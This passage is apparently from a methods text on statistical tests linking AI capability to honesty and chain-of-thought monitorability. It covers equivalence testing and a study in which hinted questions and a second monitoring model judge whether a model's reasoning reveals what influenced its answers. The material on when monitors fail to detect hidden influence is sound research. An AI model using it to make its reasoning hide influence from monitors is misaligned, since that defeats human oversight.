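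More data won't help if opposite slopes cancel. The languages study has a clear example in its reasoning subjects, where the slope after an inserted mistake was almost zero (+0.01). Resck and colleagues split reliance into two factors:

reliance = share of answers that the mistake affects × average size of the effect

In languages with less text, the mistake affected more answers but had a smaller effect on each. For instance, if it affects 20% of answers by 3 units in one language and 30% by 2 units in another, reliance is 0.6 in both. The slope is flat because the two changes offset each other, but each would matter to someone who uses the reasoning to monitor a model. On knowledge subjects, the changes did not cancel out, because the share of affected answers rose from 4% in English to 35% in Yoruba while the size of the effect showed no significant trend.

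Opposite slopes in different tasks or different models can also cancel out. Plotting the slope separately for each model and each kind of task will often show this, though with few cells many of those slopes will differ by chance.

The regression may also have removed the link because it includes a constant for each model. If greater capability makes a model more honest by the same amount on every task, these constants absorb the whole effect and the residual slope is zero. Similarly, confidence and reliance are correlated in the languages study, but a researcher who included a constant for each language would conclude that they were unrelated.

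A null result from a two-way regression therefore can't show that capability and a property are unrelated across models. The model-level slope from a between-within regression estimates that relationship, but differences between developers can confound it.

### Equivalence tests

To claim that a slope is negligible, we have to decide how large a slope must be to matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical practice, calls this the smallest effect size of interest.

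An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the slope is at least as large as the margin. We then test whether the data let us reject that assumption. The standard procedure is two one-sided tests, one against slopes above the upper margin and one against slopes below the lower margin. Both must be significant at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie inside the margins.

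Suppose we decide that a slope between −0.1 and +0.1 is too small to matter, so that ten points of capability go with less than one point of honesty. With 80 degrees of freedom, four studies might give these results:

| Slope | Standard error | 90% interval | Different from zero at 5% | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | 0.04 | −0.05 to +0.09 | No | Negligible |
| +0.02 | 0.20 | −0.31 to +0.35 | No | Inconclusive |
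| +0.06 | 0.02 | +0.03 to +0.09 | Yes | Real but negligible |
| +0.30 | 0.05 | +0.22 to +0.38 | Yes | Large enough to matter |

The first two studies have the same slope, and neither slope is significant in an ordinary test, but only the first study is evidence that the association is small.

Researchers often treat failing to find an effect as showing that there is none. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) reanalysed the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in leading economics journals. Between 36% and 63% of those estimates failed equivalence tests with generous margins. Fitzgerald recommends asking independent experts or affected people to set the margin, because researchers who choose it themselves can make it wide enough to pass. He also recommends a procedure that allows "inconclusive" as a result. Many published null results in medicine and psychology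 are inconclusive. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) applied equivalence tests to findings from a large replication project in cancer biology and found 11 studies with no evidence for either the presence or the absence of an effect.

Choi and colleagues' residual correlation of −0.03 between general knowledge and attack success is a similar case. The 90% interval runs from −0.21 to +0.15 if we treat the cells as independent, and allowing for clusters would widen it. The correlation is probably not strong, but the interval includes correlations of 0.1 in either direction, so a researcher who cares about correlations that small couldn't call it negligible.

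Margins in standard units, such as standard deviations of honesty per standard deviation of capability, need a special test. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) points out that we can't simply use such a margin in the ordinary procedure, and develops a test for standardized slopes. One reason is that the standard deviations are estimates. A margin in percentage points avoids this problem and is easier to explain.

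Measurement error is more dangerous in an equivalence test than in an ordinary one, because it can shrink the estimate of a large slope until it looks negligible. If the reliability of the capability remainders is 0.43, as in the earlier example, we should divide the interval in the table's first row by 0.43. It then runs from −0.11 to +0.20, and the study is inconclusive. Without this correction, collecting more data of the same quality makes us more likely to wrongly conclude that the slope is negligible.

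Equivalence tests also require a lot of data. If the true slope is zero, the margin has to be about 2.9 standard errors for the test to have an 80% chance of confirming that the slope is negligible. In the earlier example, ten models and ten tasks gave a standard error of 0.19, so the study could only confirm that the slope was smaller than about 0.5. That would rarely satisfy anyone worried about a link.

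### What intervention adds

The languages study already includes an intervention. Resck and colleagues altered the reasoning, so when an answer changed, they knew the alteration had caused it. But nobody assigned each language its amount of text, so the slope across languages is still an association. They conclude that their evidence is consistent with their hypothesis but "does not establish its mechanism".

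Researchers can learn how training affects a property by assigning the training themselves. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) did this for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass a check, such as correct answers. Earlier studies had reported that monitorability, which is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what influenced its answer, often improved early in this training even though nobody rewarded it.

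They measured it by adding misleading hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong answer. A second model read the reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score combines how often this monitor detected real influence with how often it avoided false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every answer would score zero.

Xiong and colleagues trained copies of two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on different kinds of data. The copies of each model shared a developer, an architecture and all earlier training, so differences between them came from the assigned data or from chance in training. The table shows the highest monitorability that some of these copies reached, on a scale from 0 to 1.

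| Training data | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| All four kinds together | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics, code and science, then instruction following | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Adding instruction-following data to the mixture raised monitorability in both models. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation between models from different developers, because the researchers chose which copy got the data. However, Xiong and colleagues report these figures without intervals, and a maximum over many noisy checkpoints tends to be too high. The copies in the last row also trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, so some of their advantage could come from the extra training. For the DeepSeek model, training on instruction-following data alone did slightly worse than the mixture without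 it.

They also tracked capability at checkpoints during training and found a "weak and variable relationship" with monitorability. In mathematics, the correlation was positive for the DeepSeek model and negative for Qwen3-4B. In code, Qwen3-4B had a clearer positive correlation. Most of the gains in monitorability came in the first 300 steps, while capability kept rising in most runs. Even skill at following instructions did not predict monitorability well. Among copies without instruction-following training, the correlation was weak or negative, so the training seems to matter more than the skill.

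The checkpoint correlations come from an experiment, but they are still only correlations, because the researchers assigned the data and not the resulting capability, and many things change during training. The measurement may also change with capability. The score leaves out questions on which the hint had no effect, so if a stronger model ignores bad hints on easy questions, its score will come from harder ones. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability is lower on harder tasks, so the model's score could fall for this reason alone.

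Two further experiments on the DeepSeek model show why capability may not have a single effect on monitorability. Allowing longer responses during mathematics training slightly improved performance but lowered average monitorability, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192. Training on hard problems instead of medium ones lowered both performance and monitorability, the latter from 0.36 to 0.21. To learn how a particular change in training will affect monitorability, a developer needs to test that change, since knowing how much it will improve capability is not enough.

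The same approach could test Resck and colleagues' proposed explanation. Researchers could train copies of one model on different amounts of Yoruba text, then alter each copy's reasoning on the same questions. If limited knowledge is the cause, copies trained on more Yoruba should rely less on their reasoning for knowledge questions, with little change for mathematics.
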